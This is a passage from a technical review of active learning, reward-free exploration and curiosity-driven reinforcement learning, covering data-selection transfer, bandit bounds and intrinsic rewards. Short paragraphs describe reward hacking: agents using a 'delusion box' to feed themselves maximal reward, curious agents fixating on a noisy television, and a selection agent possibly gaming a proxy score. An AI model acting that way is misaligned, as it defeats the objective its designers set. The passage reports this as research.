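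*Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG doesn't account for how a label would help the model learn its *hyperparameters*, higher-level settings such as how quickly a curve is expected to vary. If those settings are wrong, the model's estimates of its own uncertainty will also be wrong, and every score in the table depends on such estimates.

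### Training one model on another's choices

All three rules compute their scores from one model's predictions, so a different model could give the same examples different scores. The two main studies of whether this matters in practice reached different conclusions.

Lowell and colleagues tried every pairing of a model that selects data with a model that trains on it. For text classification they used an LSTM, a convolutional neural network (CNN) and a support vector machine (SVM), an older method that separates classes using weighted word counts. For finding names in text they used a neural tagger and a conditional random field (CRF), an older statistical method for labelling sequences of words. The table gives some of their results for selection by uncertainty with a training set of 20% of the pool. Each figure is an average over ten runs. The classification figures are accuracies, and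 the name-finding figures are F1 scores, which penalise both missed names and false alarms.

| Task | Model trained | Random sample | Its own choices | Other models' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LSTM | 67.2 | 67.0 | 65.1 (SVM), 65.8 (CNN) |
| Types of question | CNN | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.7 (SVM), 78.0 (LSTM) |
| Product reviews | CNN | 74.1 | 74.8 | 74.5 (SVM), 71.5 (LSTM) |
| Names in text | CRF | 77.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 (neural tagger) |
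| Names in text | Neural tagger | 84.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 (CRF) |

In text classification, data chosen by another model beat random data in only 37.5% of cases overall, but the results varied considerably with the model being trained. With this rule and training size, data chosen by another model beat random data in nine of 16 cases when the CNN or SVM was being trained, but in only one of eight when the LSTM was. Most of the gaps were small, often a point or less, so individual cases could easily have gone the other way.

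Some of the failures happened because the chosen data was bad for all three models tested, including the type used to choose it, rather than because it didn't transfer. Lowell and colleagues also tested *query by committee*, which trains ten copies of a model on different random parts of the labelled data and selects the examples they disagree about most. On product reviews, the examples that a committee of LSTMs chose cut the LSTM's own accuracy to 65.4%, from 68.0% with random data. They also cut the CNN's accuracy from 74.1% to 65.2% and the SVM's from 73.6% to 65.7%.

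Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *Selection via Proxy*, hoped that data selected by a small model would also be useful for training a large one. Active learning retrains the model after each round of labels, which is slow when the model is large. They therefore had the small model (the proxy) do all the selecting, and trained the large model (the target) only once, at the end. On CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, the proxy was a 20-layer network that took about half an hour to train, and the target was a 164-layer network that took four hours. Each run began with labels for a random 2% of the images and added more in rounds, up to half of the dataset.

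The proxy was a worse classifier than the large network, with an error rate about 2.5 percentage points higher, but it was about as good at selecting data. Across the datasets tested, the large network's final error when trained on the proxy's selections was often within 0.1 percentage points of its error when trained on its own. The selection stage also ran up to seven times faster on CIFAR10. On a set of 3.6 million Amazon reviews, a simple text classifier selected data for a 29-layer network up to 41.9 times faster than the network could. With large budgets, the network made up to 14% fewer errors than it did with random data. But when the task was to predict the exact number of stars instead of whether a review was positive, neither model's selections beat random sampling.

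To find out why this worked, Coleman and colleagues had networks of different depths rank the CIFAR10 images by uncertainty. The rankings from two different networks agreed about as closely as those from two training runs of the same network. A large model that selected its own data would therefore have chosen much the same examples as the proxy.

The small network selected useful examples nearly as well as the large one, but it was a clearly worse classifier. This is a form of separability in training, because engineers can put selection in its own component. However, nobody in this study trained that component to be good at selecting.

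### The tandem experiment

Reinforcement learning is a harsher test, because an agent's choices determine what happens to it as well as which examples it sees. Ostrovski and colleagues modelled their experiment on a 1963 study by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, who linked two young animals so that both saw the same scenes but only one controlled their movements. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

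In the *tandem* experiment, the Atari study from the first section, a passive agent generally failed to learn from the moves of an active agent with the same design but different random starting weights. After 100 million steps, they disagreed about the best move in more than 75% of the situations the active agent encountered, averaged over 57 games.

The likely cause is missing corrective feedback. Each agent estimates the reward each possible move will lead to, and usually makes the move with the highest estimate. If the active agent overestimates the value of steering left, it steers left, earns less than it predicted, and lowers the estimate. The passive agent may overestimate a different move, such as firing. If the active agent rarely fires, the shared data contains little to correct that error, and the passive agent will keep firing whenever it plays for itself.

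A variant called the *forked tandem* counts against the explanation that data suited one agent but not the other because they started with different weights. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent for a while and then copied it, so both had identical weights. They froze one copy, let it keep playing, and trained the other on the frozen copy's moves. In all but the easiest games, the copy in training rapidly got worse, even though it started as a good player and its data came from a player identical to its former self. A frozen expert rarely makes bad moves, so its data contains little information about how bad they are, and the other copy's estimates for those moves can drift.

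Several other variations point the same way. Training the passive agent more on the same data made it worse. It did better relative to the active agent when the active agent made more random moves, which put more of the neglected moves into the data. The gap between the two agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%. So the passive agent could learn well from the other agent's data, as long as it also had some that exposed its own mistakes.

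The experiment is limited evidence about information-seeking because the active agent never deliberately tried to learn. It chose nearly all of its moves to earn reward and the rest at random. An agent that explored to reduce uncertainty might have tried more of the moves the active agent rarely tried, and so produced more useful data. Ostrovski and colleagues also did not compare the active agent's data with an equal amount from an agent that moved entirely at random. The experiment does show that data can be sufficient for the learner that generated it but not for an identical learner that didn't.

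Psychologists run similar experiments on people, called *yoked* studies. One participant chooses which examples to see, and a partner then sees the same examples in the same order. Choosers have two possible advantages. They may get better data, since they can skip examples they already know how to classify, and the act of choosing may itself help them learn. Giving both people the same data removes the first advantage. However, a partner who does worse may simply be less engaged, or may need more time to take in each example because it arrives without warning. The chooser may also have been testing one guess while the partner had a different one in mind. Differences in engagement can't explain the results of the tandem experiment, because its learners are software.

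### Why the results differ

Machine learners can also start from different guesses. In the water-sample example, a second laboratory that also assumes a single switch can use the first laboratory's ten results to locate the switch just as precisely. But a laboratory that suspects several separate bands of growth will learn much less from them, because halving puts seven of the ten tests within a stretch of about 125 samples. Ten random tests would have been spread more evenly and given it a better chance of noticing a second band.

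Data chosen by one learner should therefore help another if the two consider similar hypotheses and are unsure about the same examples. Coleman and colleagues' rankings fit this explanation. Lowell and colleagues' results fit it less well, since the CRF and the neural tagger are very different models and each benefited from the other's choices. The simple Amazon classifier and the 29-layer network are also very different, so a difference in design doesn't by itself prevent one learner's chosen data from helping another.

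The amount of data may be part of the answer. Lowell and colleagues' text classifiers trained on between about 300 and 1,700 labelled examples, while Coleman and colleagues' models had thousands of labelled images or hundreds of thousands of reviews. A model trained on 300 examples estimates its own uncertainty poorly, so its choices may reflect accidents of its training more than real difficulty in the examples. This would also explain why some of Lowell and colleagues' selections were bad for every model. Neither study varied the amount of data and the type of model separately enough to confirm this.

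Selection also introduces *sampling bias*. A model normally learns by minimising its average error on the training set, which stands in for its average error on everything it will meet. When a selection rule picks out unusual and difficult examples, the training set no longer resembles the population, and that average is wrong. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that correct it. If the pool has N examples and the learner will label M of them, the m-th example chosen gets the weight

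v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1)

where q_m is the probability with which the rule chose that example at that step. Suppose that the pool has 1,000 examples and the learner will label ten. If the rule was ten times as likely as random sampling to choose the first example, that example gets a weight of about 0.11. If the rule was only a fifth as likely to choose it, the weight is about 5. Examples that the rule favoured count for less, and the weighted average is correct in expectation for any model whose parameters don't depend on the sample.

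If sampling bias were the main reason that selected data fails to help, these weights should improve training. They did for linear regression, where a straight line can't follow every point and too many unusual points pull it away from the rest. But when Farquhar and colleagues trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, the weights made it slightly worse. They argue that two biases had been cancelling out. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its training error too low, while choosing difficult examples makes the training error too high. The weights remove only the second bias, which can leave a larger total bias.

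Farquhar and colleagues didn't train one model on another's selections, so their result bears on portability only indirectly. It suggests that sampling bias matters most when the second learner is a simple model, and that correcting it would probably not have fixed the results of Lowell and colleagues' LSTM. The weights can still make selected data more reusable, because anyone who receives the data can correct for the selection if the original team recorded the selection probabilities. This works only if every example had some chance of being selected. Lowell and colleagues always took the highest-scoring examples, so no weighting could fully recover the original population from their training sets.

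### Language models

These studies of portability date from 2018 to 2021, and none of them used a large language model. Selection rules from the same tradition are still used with newer kinds of model. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts EPIG to tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and predict a missing column from labelled rows placed in their context. To score an unlabelled row, the method adds it to the context with each of its possible labels and measures how much the predictions for the target rows change. The score is zero exactly when no possible label would change those predictions. This is practical because the model's weights stay frozen, so trying out a label requires no retraining. But the scores come from one model's predictions, so they don't show that a different model would benefit from the same rows.

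Neither the 37.5% figure nor Coleman and colleagues' success can be assumed to hold for language models that choose fine-tuning data. Large language models train on heavily overlapping text, which could make them unsure about the same things and make data chosen by one more useful to another. But a model like Zweiger and colleagues' is rewarded only for its own improvement, so it could specialise in data that fills its own gaps.

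AutoData, the document-selecting agent described at the start, scores each selection by training a small stand-in model, so it depends on the large model benefiting from the same documents as the small one. Coleman and colleagues found this kind of portability, but their proxy only ranked examples by its own uncertainty. An agent that rewrites its selection program to raise the small model's score could also find documents that fill gaps only the small model has.

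## Exploring first and receiving the goal later

The selection rules in the previous section all served a task that someone had already chosen. Separability in planning is the stronger claim that an agent can gather data before it knows its goal without needing many more steps. Researchers have calculated how many steps this takes, first for choices between a few options and then for whole environments.

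### Learning which option is best

The simplest setting is the *multi-armed bandit*. In each round, an agent chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. It doesn't know any arm's average reward, and it learns only about the arm it chose. Suppose a company has three face creams, which work for 60%, 50% and 40% of people, and tests one cream on one volunteer at a time.

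*Regret* is the reward that the agent loses by not choosing the best arm every time. On average, each test of the second-best cream adds 0.1 to the regret, and each test of the worst adds 0.2. To keep regret low, a strategy must soon give most volunteers the cream that looks best and test the others only occasionally. With the best strategies, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

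But low regret is not always the aim. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) contrast trials of treatments for a severe disease with trials of cosmetics. In the disease trial, every patient who gets the worse treatment is a serious loss. In the cosmetics trial, the aim is to minimize *simple regret*, the difference in quality between the best cream and the one the company finally sells. They proved that the lower a strategy keeps its regret during the trial, the higher its simple regret must be in the long run.

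Suppose that the company tests each cream on 1,000 volunteers and sells the one that worked most often. Its regret during the trial is 300. By Bubeck and colleagues' bound, its expected simple regret is at most

0.1 × e^(−0.1² × 1000) + 0.2 × e^(−0.2² × 1000)

which is less than 0.000005. Doubling the number of volunteers divides the bound by about 22,000, and doubling it again divides it by the square of that. If the company instead used a strategy whose regret grows logarithmically, its simple regret could fall only as a power of the number of volunteers, so each doubling would eventually do no more than divide it by some fixed number.

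The proof uses the case where the best cream and the worst have both failed on everyone who tried them. Their records then look the same, so the company has no good reason to pick the best one. If 20 people try a cream that works half the time, it fails on all of them about once in a million trials. If 300 people try it, the chance is about 1 in 10⁹⁰. A low-regret strategy tests bad-looking creams on very few people, so this kind of bad luck can still mislead it.

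Gathering evidence for a final choice therefore calls for different behaviour from earning reward along the way. This gives some support for treating information-seeking as a separate capability, although the two goals conflict only partly. An agent that keeps its regret low has usually chosen the best arm most of the time, so it can reasonably recommend an arm it chose often. Bubeck and colleagues also found that low-regret strategies can make better final choices than testing every arm equally when the number of rounds is moderate, because equal testing uses many rounds on clearly bad arms.

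### The price of a strict split

Even when every round counts, a company might prefer to test first and then commit to one option. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, studied this plan for two arms, using the example of a company choosing between two website layouts. An *explore-then-commit* strategy alternates between the layouts until the evidence is strong enough, then uses the apparent winner for the rest of the month. An interleaved strategy can return to either layout at any time.

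Suppose that the rewards follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and that the two averages differ by Δ, which the company doesn't know. Over T visitors, the leading terms of the regret are

explore-then-commit: 4 ln(T)/Δ

best interleaved strategy: 2 ln(T)/Δ

If Δ is 0.2 and there are a million visitors, ln(T) is about 13.8, so the regret is about 276 for the strict split and 138 for the interleaved strategy. About 1,380 visitors see the worse layout under the strict split, compared with about 690 under the interleaved strategy. Choosing a layout at random for each visitor would give a regret of 100,000, so either strategy avoids nearly all of the possible loss.

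The factor of two arises because an agent that separates exploring from earning gives up the information it would have gained while earning. Committing to the wrong layout loses so much that the chance of doing it has to be roughly 1 in T. After n visitors have seen each layout, the estimated difference between the averages has a variance of 2/n, and the chance that it has the wrong sign is about e^(−nΔ²/4). Setting this equal to 1/T gives n = 4 ln(T)/Δ². The interleaved strategy shows the better layout to almost everyone, so it learns that layout's average almost exactly without losing anything. Only the worse layout's average remains uncertain, with a variance of 1/n, and the same reasoning gives n = 2 ln(T)/Δ².

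The ratio is also two if the company knows the size of the difference but not which layout is better. The regret in the example would then be about 69 for the strict split and 35 for the interleaved strategy. The strict split's regret would rise to 276 if the company also had to fix the length of the test in advance, so fixing the length can add more regret than the split does.

These are long-run results. In Garivier and colleagues' simulations with the same Δ, explore-then-commit did very well in short runs, and the interleaved strategies beat it only when T was much larger than about 250. The penalty can also shrink when there are more arms. With 101 arms, 100 of them equally bad, a well-designed split loses at most 10% more in the long run. According to *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020), a plan that explores and commits twice can reach the best possible long-run rate. It commits to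 the apparent winner for long enough to estimate that arm precisely, then tests the other arms again before committing for good.

An agent in a bandit problem can therefore separate exploration from exploitation without losing too much reward, but it sees the reward while it explores. It already knows what counts as success and only has to learn which arm achieves it.

### Exploring an environment without a reward

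In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) removed the reward from the first phase. Their agent moves through an environment with S states, such as positions in a warehouse, and chooses one of A actions at each step. Each action leads to the next state with a probability the agent doesn't know. After H steps the episode ends and the agent starts again.

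In the exploration phase, the agent records where its actions led and sees no reward. In the planning phase, someone specifies how much reward, between 0 and 1, each action in each state earns, and the agent must find a plan using only its records. The exploration was good enough if the plan's expected total reward is within a small amount ε of the best possible, whatever reward the person specifies.

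The method has four steps:

1. For each state and each time step, the agent gives itself a temporary reward for being in that state at that time, and uses an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm to learn how to get there.
2. It gathers data by repeatedly picking one of these learned routes at random and following it, taking a random action when it reaches the target.
3. It estimates from the data how likely each action is to lead to each next state.
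4. When the real reward arrives, it computes a plan using the estimates.

The agent ignores states that it could almost never reach, since they can't add much to the expected reward. The first three steps don't require the eventual goal, but in the first step the agent still pursues goals, one for every state and time.

An earlier, seemingly simpler algorithm spreads visits as evenly as possible by maximising the entropy of the agent's position. Jin and colleagues calculated that its guarantee would require a number of episodes that grows with S⁵, compared with S² for their own method.

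Even S² is a high price. Jin and colleagues proved that no method can do better than S² in the worst case, whereas an agent that knows its reward from the beginning needs a number of episodes proportional to S. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, settled how the cost depends on H when the environment's probabilities can change from one time step to the next. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes is

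one known reward: H³SA/ε²

any reward, revealed afterwards: H³S²A/ε²

In a warehouse with 100 positions, preparing for every possible goal can therefore take about 100 times as many episodes as preparing for one.

The extra factor comes from how much the agent has to know about each action. Suppose a chute in the warehouse drops the robot at one of 100 positions at random. If the robot knows which shelf it must reach, it needs to estimate only one number, the average value of using the chute. If the goal could be anything, it needs the probability of each of the 100 landing positions. Otherwise someone could put the reward at exactly those positions whose probabilities the robot has overestimated, and the robot would choose the chute when it shouldn't. Estimating the probabilities accurately enough to prevent this takes roughly 100 times as many trips as estimating one average.

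This worst case arises only when the set of possible goals is very large. Ridel and Cohen also analyse *reward-agnostic* exploration, in which the reward will come from a list drawn up beforehand, whose length can be any fixed power of S, A and H. The factor of S disappears from the leading term, so preparing for every reward on the list takes about as much exploration as preparing for one. However, their guarantee includes a second term, which is smaller than the leading term only if ε is below about 1/(HS). With 100 positions and ten steps per episode, that means coming within 0.001 of the best plan, when the total reward can be as high as 10. An earlier algorithm had the same leading term, but its second term was so large that ε would have to be below about 10⁻¹¹.

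Many environments are also more regular than a table of unrelated states. In a *linear* model, the rewards and the probabilities of the next state depend linearly on d known features of each state and action. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) gives a method that prepares for any reward in a number of episodes proportional to d²H⁵/ε², and proves that, in the worst case, an agent that knows its reward needs at least d²H²/ε². Both grow with d², so the gap between them no longer depends on the size of the environment.

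| Environment | One known reward | Any reward, revealed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Table of S states | about H³SA/ε² | about H³S²A/ε² |
| Linear in d features | at least d²H²/ε² | at most d²H⁵/ε² |

The number of states doesn't appear in the second row, so a warehouse with a million positions could be manageable if 20 features describe it well. But the gap closes partly because the known-reward problem gets harder. In the hardest linear environments, even an agent with a single goal must learn roughly as much as an agent preparing for every goal. Someone also has to choose features that can express any reward that might come later.

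### Goals chosen after seeing the data

Whether a goal is hard to prepare for depends partly on when someone chooses it. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) studies this for agents that face a series of goals. *Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent scores each action by adding the reward it expects to the information it expects to gain. The paper compares such agents with a standard type of reinforcement-learning agent, which adds a bonus based on how wrong its estimate of an action's value could be.

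When the reward stays the same throughout, giving the agent the usual bonus for expected information gain does harm. The expected gain from trying an action falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried it, while the likely error in the agent's estimate of the action's value falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N. After 10,000 tries, the error is a hundredth of its original size, but the gain is a ten-thousandth. If the best action does badly in its first few tries, the bonus may be too small to make the agent ever try it again. The agent's regret, which is the reward it loses by not choosing the best action, then grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

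One part of the standard active-inference score also suffers from the noisy-television problem. It rewards unpredictable next states, so even an agent that knows everything about its environment can keep choosing an action because the outcome is random.

Taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it suitably makes the bonus shrink at the right rate. The corrected agent eventually stops losing reward, but its guarantee is no better than that of an agent that only counts how often it has tried each action. In these results, then, seeking information brings no advantage under a fixed reward, even after the correction.

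The comparison changes if an adversary picks each new goal after looking at the agent's data. The standard agent's bonus accounts for errors in the value of one goal at a time, so the adversary can look for a goal whose value the agent has badly misjudged. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the standard agent they analyse can lose reward at an almost constant rate. The corrected information-seeking agent continues to improve, because its bonus limits the error for all goals at once. Its regret can be higher than under a fixed goal by a factor of about √S. Reaching a given average regret per episode therefore takes about S times as many episodes, the same increase as in Jin and colleagues' setting.

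The adversary represents anything that makes goals depend on the data, including an agent that chooses its next goal based on what it has found. If all the goals are fixed before the first episode, the problem is no harder, even if every episode has a different goal. An older method, which bounds the total error in each action's estimated probabilities, gives the same protection as information gain. Information-seeking works here because it is one way to learn the environment's probabilities in full, not because entropy has a special role.

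These results come from a new theoretical preprint by Kandemir and Çelikok, who disclose that they used AI systems in every step of the work and that AI agents found the counterexamples behind the lower bounds. The details therefore deserve more caution than the older results above.

### Experiments with simulated bodies

The theory mostly concerns worst cases. Two well-known experiments suggest that exploring first can work much better than the worst case for ordinary goals.

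*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) describes Plan2Explore, an agent that controls simulated bodies using only camera images and learns a model that predicts what will happen next. Several predictors, trained on the same data, each forecast the result of an action. As with BALD, the agent has something to learn where they disagree. It uses its model to plan routes to such situations before it has visited them. After exploring, it receives a reward for a particular task and practises inside the learned model. Sekar and colleagues reported that it performed nearly as well as an agent that had received the task's reward all along.

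In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) separated the data from the agent that gathered it. In their method, ExORL, one agent explores without a task, a program labels each recorded step with the reward it would have earned in a later task, and a new agent learns that task from the labelled records alone. The same records can serve many tasks, because only the labels change. Yarats and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms could learn well from this data, matching or beating algorithms designed for learning from fixed records.

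This bears on the tandem experiment, where the active Atari agent pursued reward and rarely made the moves that would have corrected the passive agent's mistakes. An agent that explores for its own sake collects more varied data, and ExORL suggests that such data is easier for other agents to learn from. But the two studies used different environments and algorithms, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

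Both experiments used tasks such as walking and running, which people had defined without looking at the data. Neither tested goals chosen to exploit the agent's errors. The tasks are closer to Ridel and Cohen's short list than to Jin and colleagues' "any reward", so good results on them don't contradict the worst-case bounds.

### Tools whose construction teaches nothing

In the settings discussed so far, the agent's possible actions stay the same. Exploration in science often involves making new actions possible, for example by building an instrument. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) shows that rules for maximising information can fail badly at this, even when the agent has a precise question to answer.

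Suppose a laboratory has a yes-or-no question about a cell, and both answers are equally likely. A stain test costs 1 and gives the right answer 51% of the time. Using a microscope also costs 1 and would settle the question, but the laboratory must first build a lens and then the microscope, which cost 3 each. The cheapest way to settle the question therefore costs 7. With the stain alone, the laboratory would need about 3,300 tests on average to be 95% sure.

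One stain test has an expected information gain of about 0.0003 bits. Building the lens has a gain of 0, because a lens alone provides no information about the cell. A rule that picks the action with the highest gain per unit of cost will therefore choose the stain, then choose it again after seeing the result. Looking two steps ahead doesn't help, since building the lens and then the microscope still provides no information. Looking three steps ahead takes the microscope's result into account, but this fails if there is one more part to build.

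Hassoon and Dredze proved this in general. For any fixed number of lookahead steps, there is a problem in which an agent following the rule never begins to build, and its cost can exceed the lowest possible cost by any factor. The proof covers rules that score an action only by its cost and by what the agent might observe within those steps, and that always rank some information above none. A language model may not judge actions this way. It might choose to build a microscope because its training text describes what microscopes are for.

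For the sensor in section two, information gain was a useful guide but the value of a single reading was not. Here information gain fails too, as the value of a single reading did there, because it is calculated only a short way ahead. A rule based on information gain that looked far enough ahead would find the microscope.

Hassoon and Dredze tested the problem on simulated circuits whose inner parts an agent could measure accurately only after building two tools. With a budget of 30, the rule that maximised information one step ahead never reached a confident answer in 100 circuits. Their own planner, which estimates how much more of the budget it needs to reach the answer, including for any tools still needed, succeeded in all 100 and used 9.2 on average. When they made the direct measurements more informative, the one-step rule also succeeded every time and used less of the budget than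 the planner. A general-purpose search that simulated many futures could solve the problem too, but it needed far more computation for each decision. All of these circuits were built to show the effect, so the results don't establish how often real research has this structure.

The planner succeeds because it starts from the question and works out which tools the answer requires. Adding useless tools did not affect it. Hassoon and Dredze also tried an agent that mostly followed a short-sighted rule but took a random action 10% of the time. When there were 64 useless tools and the direct measurements were nearly worthless, this agent built 24 tools on average, most of them useless, and never reached an answer, even with a budget of 300.

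An agent exploring before anyone has asked a question is in a similar position, because it can't tell which tools will matter. An agent using Jin and colleagues' method would build the microscope, because the method aims to reach every state and having a microscope is a different state from not having one. But the agent would also try to build everything else. A laboratory that could build any combination of 64 tools would have at least 2⁶⁴ states, and the amount of exploration needed to prepare for every goal grows with the square of the number of states.

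## Rewarding information and rewarding only the task

Most of the explorers in the previous section followed procedures that researchers had designed in advance. Agents can also learn to explore from a reward. Designers can reward the agent for information itself, or reward it only for the task and set up training so that gathering information increases that reward. Rewarding information gives information-seeking its own training signal, which separability in training requires. Rewarding only the task tests whether agents can learn to seek information without that signal.

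### Knowledge-seeking agents

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate. It gives more weight to environments with shorter programs and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) pointed out that AIXI needs a "teacher" to define its rewards. His *knowledge-seeking agent* plans the same way, but its utility depends only on what it learns about its environment.

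Orseau's early versions sought improbable observations. This works if nothing in the environment is random. Suppose an agent is considering eight equally likely environments, and pressing a button turns on a red light in one of them and a green light in the other seven. Red has a probability of 1/8, so seeing it gives 3 bits of surprise (−log₂ 1/8). It also leaves only one possible environment, so the agent's entropy falls by 3 bits. Green gives 0.19 bits of surprise and lowers the entropy by 0.19 bits, so surprise equals information gained for both colors.

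They come apart when the environment contains noise, as with the unrelated coin in section two. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore changed the utility to

u = H(beliefs before the observation) − H(beliefs after it)

where the beliefs are about which environment is the real one. The average of u over the possible observations is the expected information gain from section two, with the whole environment as the unknown. Orseau and colleagues proved that this agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids traps it could never escape. It also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

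*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gives four kinds of agent access to a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite what its sensors report. An agent that maximises reward can use the box to show itself the highest possible reward, and one that maximises correct predictions can use it to show itself a signal that never changes. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to use the box, because it learns nothing about the environment from a signal it wrote itself.

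Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested simplified agents in small mazes. One tile in each maze was a dispenser that gave rewards at random. Agents that sought surprise could stay at the dispenser indefinitely, because its rewards remained unpredictable. The agent that sought information gain walked past it, and in one run discovered more than 90% of the maze within 440 steps.

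That agent started out uncertain about the whole layout. Aslanides and colleagues also gave it a narrower model, in which only the dispenser's location was unknown. With that model, the agent had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser, so it wandered at random. How much reason the agent had to explore therefore depended on what its model treated as unknown, a choice section two discussed in theory.

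Aslanides and colleagues also note that their knowledge-seeking agents differ from the reward-seeking one only in the utility function, and use the same code to update beliefs and plan ahead. This supports separability in definition, since the knowledge-seeking utility functions don't refer to a task. But it also means these agents have no special faculty for finding information, because they use a general planner to maximise it.

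### Four intrinsic rewards

Practical systems use an *intrinsic reward*, a training reward that a program computes from the agent's surprise, uncertainty or learning rather than from the task. Four types are common.

**Prediction error.** The agent trains a network f to predict what it will see next. After it sees x, takes action a and then sees x′, the reward is

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

where φ converts an image into a shorter list of features. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used this reward. It is high in places the agent has rarely visited, because the network has had little practice there.

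**Random network distillation.** *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaced predicting the future with copying a network whose weights are random and never change. A second network is trained to copy the first one's output on everything the agent sees, and the agent's reward is the copying error. The copy is accurate for familiar observations and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the error measures novelty. With this reward added to the game's own reward, an agent beat average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. According to the paper, no earlier method had done this without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

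**Information gain about a dynamics model.** In *VIME* (2016), Houthooft, Chen and colleagues gave the agent a network that predicts the results of actions and holds a probability distribution over its own weights. The reward is how far an observation moves that distribution:

r = KL(beliefs about the weights after ‖ beliefs before)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the agent updated its beliefs exactly, the expected value of this reward would be the expected information gain about the weights. VIME is therefore a practical counterpart to Orseau and colleagues' agent, but the unknown is one neural network's weights instead of all possible environments.

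**Learning progress.** The reward is how much an update improves the agent's predictions:

r = error before the update − error after the update

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both this reward and the prediction-error reward in 1991. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), learning progress was the earliest remedy for the noisy-television problem, which appeared as soon as researchers tried prediction error in random environments.

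### The noisy-television problem

Prediction error can work well as the only reward. Burda and colleagues trained curious agents this way in 54 environments, using game scores only to evaluate them afterwards. In 75% of the 48 Atari games, the curious agent with the best features scored higher than an agent that acted at random. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels.

In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, each broken brick makes the pattern more complicated and so harder to predict. Losing the last life resets the bricks to a familiar pattern, so a curious agent also has a reason to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that such results reflect game designers' habit of rewarding progress with new sights. When novelty and score were unrelated, the curious agent could do worse than the random one, as in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. A high score therefore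 doesn't show that the agent gathered information useful for any goal.

Surprise is a poor measure of learning when something in the environment is random. Suppose a room contains a television that shows one of 1,000 images at random each time the agent presses a button, and a switch that always turns on the same one of two lamps, though the agent doesn't know which. Even a perfect model of the television gives each image a probability of 1/1,000, so every press produces about 10 bits of surprise. The switch produces 1 bit the first time and nothing afterwards. After 100 presses of each, the television has produced about 997 bits of surprise and the switch 1, but the agent has learned only from the switch.

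Burda and colleagues built this situation in a simulated maze with nine rooms. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room and nothing anywhere else. An agent with only this reward didn't find the room in any trial, while one that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Then they added a television and an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, although the agents sometimes still learned to reach the room with enough training.

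*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) interprets the curiosity reward as an estimate of the value of information. The estimate assumes that the error will shrink as the agent sees the same thing again. The error on a random screen never shrinks, so the agent keeps earning reward for watching it and learns nothing. The paper classes this as *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The same failure can happen without randomness if the agent's model is too small to learn a pattern and so keeps making errors.

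### Rewards that avoid it, and what they require

One approach is to filter the noise out of the images. Burda and colleagues got their best features from a network trained to guess, from two successive images, which action the agent had taken. Representing a television that changes on its own does little to improve that guess. But if the agent can change the channel, representing the picture helps the network guess the action. This is why they gave their agent an action that changed the channel.

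Random network distillation solves part of the problem. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, so the copy eventually learns to match those outputs if a television shuffles only a few images. But *BAMDP Shaping* notes that an endless supply of new images could still keep the agent watching forever.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several rewards in a grid of 900 squares. Each square showed a pattern of 200 black or white pixels, which stayed fixed in one half of the grid and changed randomly on every visit in the other. All the agents trained the same type of prediction network for 35,000 steps, so any difference in accuracy came from the squares they chose to visit. The table gives each network's average error on the fixed, learnable half.

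| Reward | Error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Learning progress after one update | 2.94 |
| Bonus for rarely visited squares | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, given the pattern | 6.84 |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus true noise | 1.74 |

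Predicting plain grey for every pixel would give an error of 7.07, so the agent with the prediction-error reward had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. Random network distillation did well only when Bhaskara and Wang gave it the agent's position and left out the pattern. This requires the designer to know already which part of the observation is noise.

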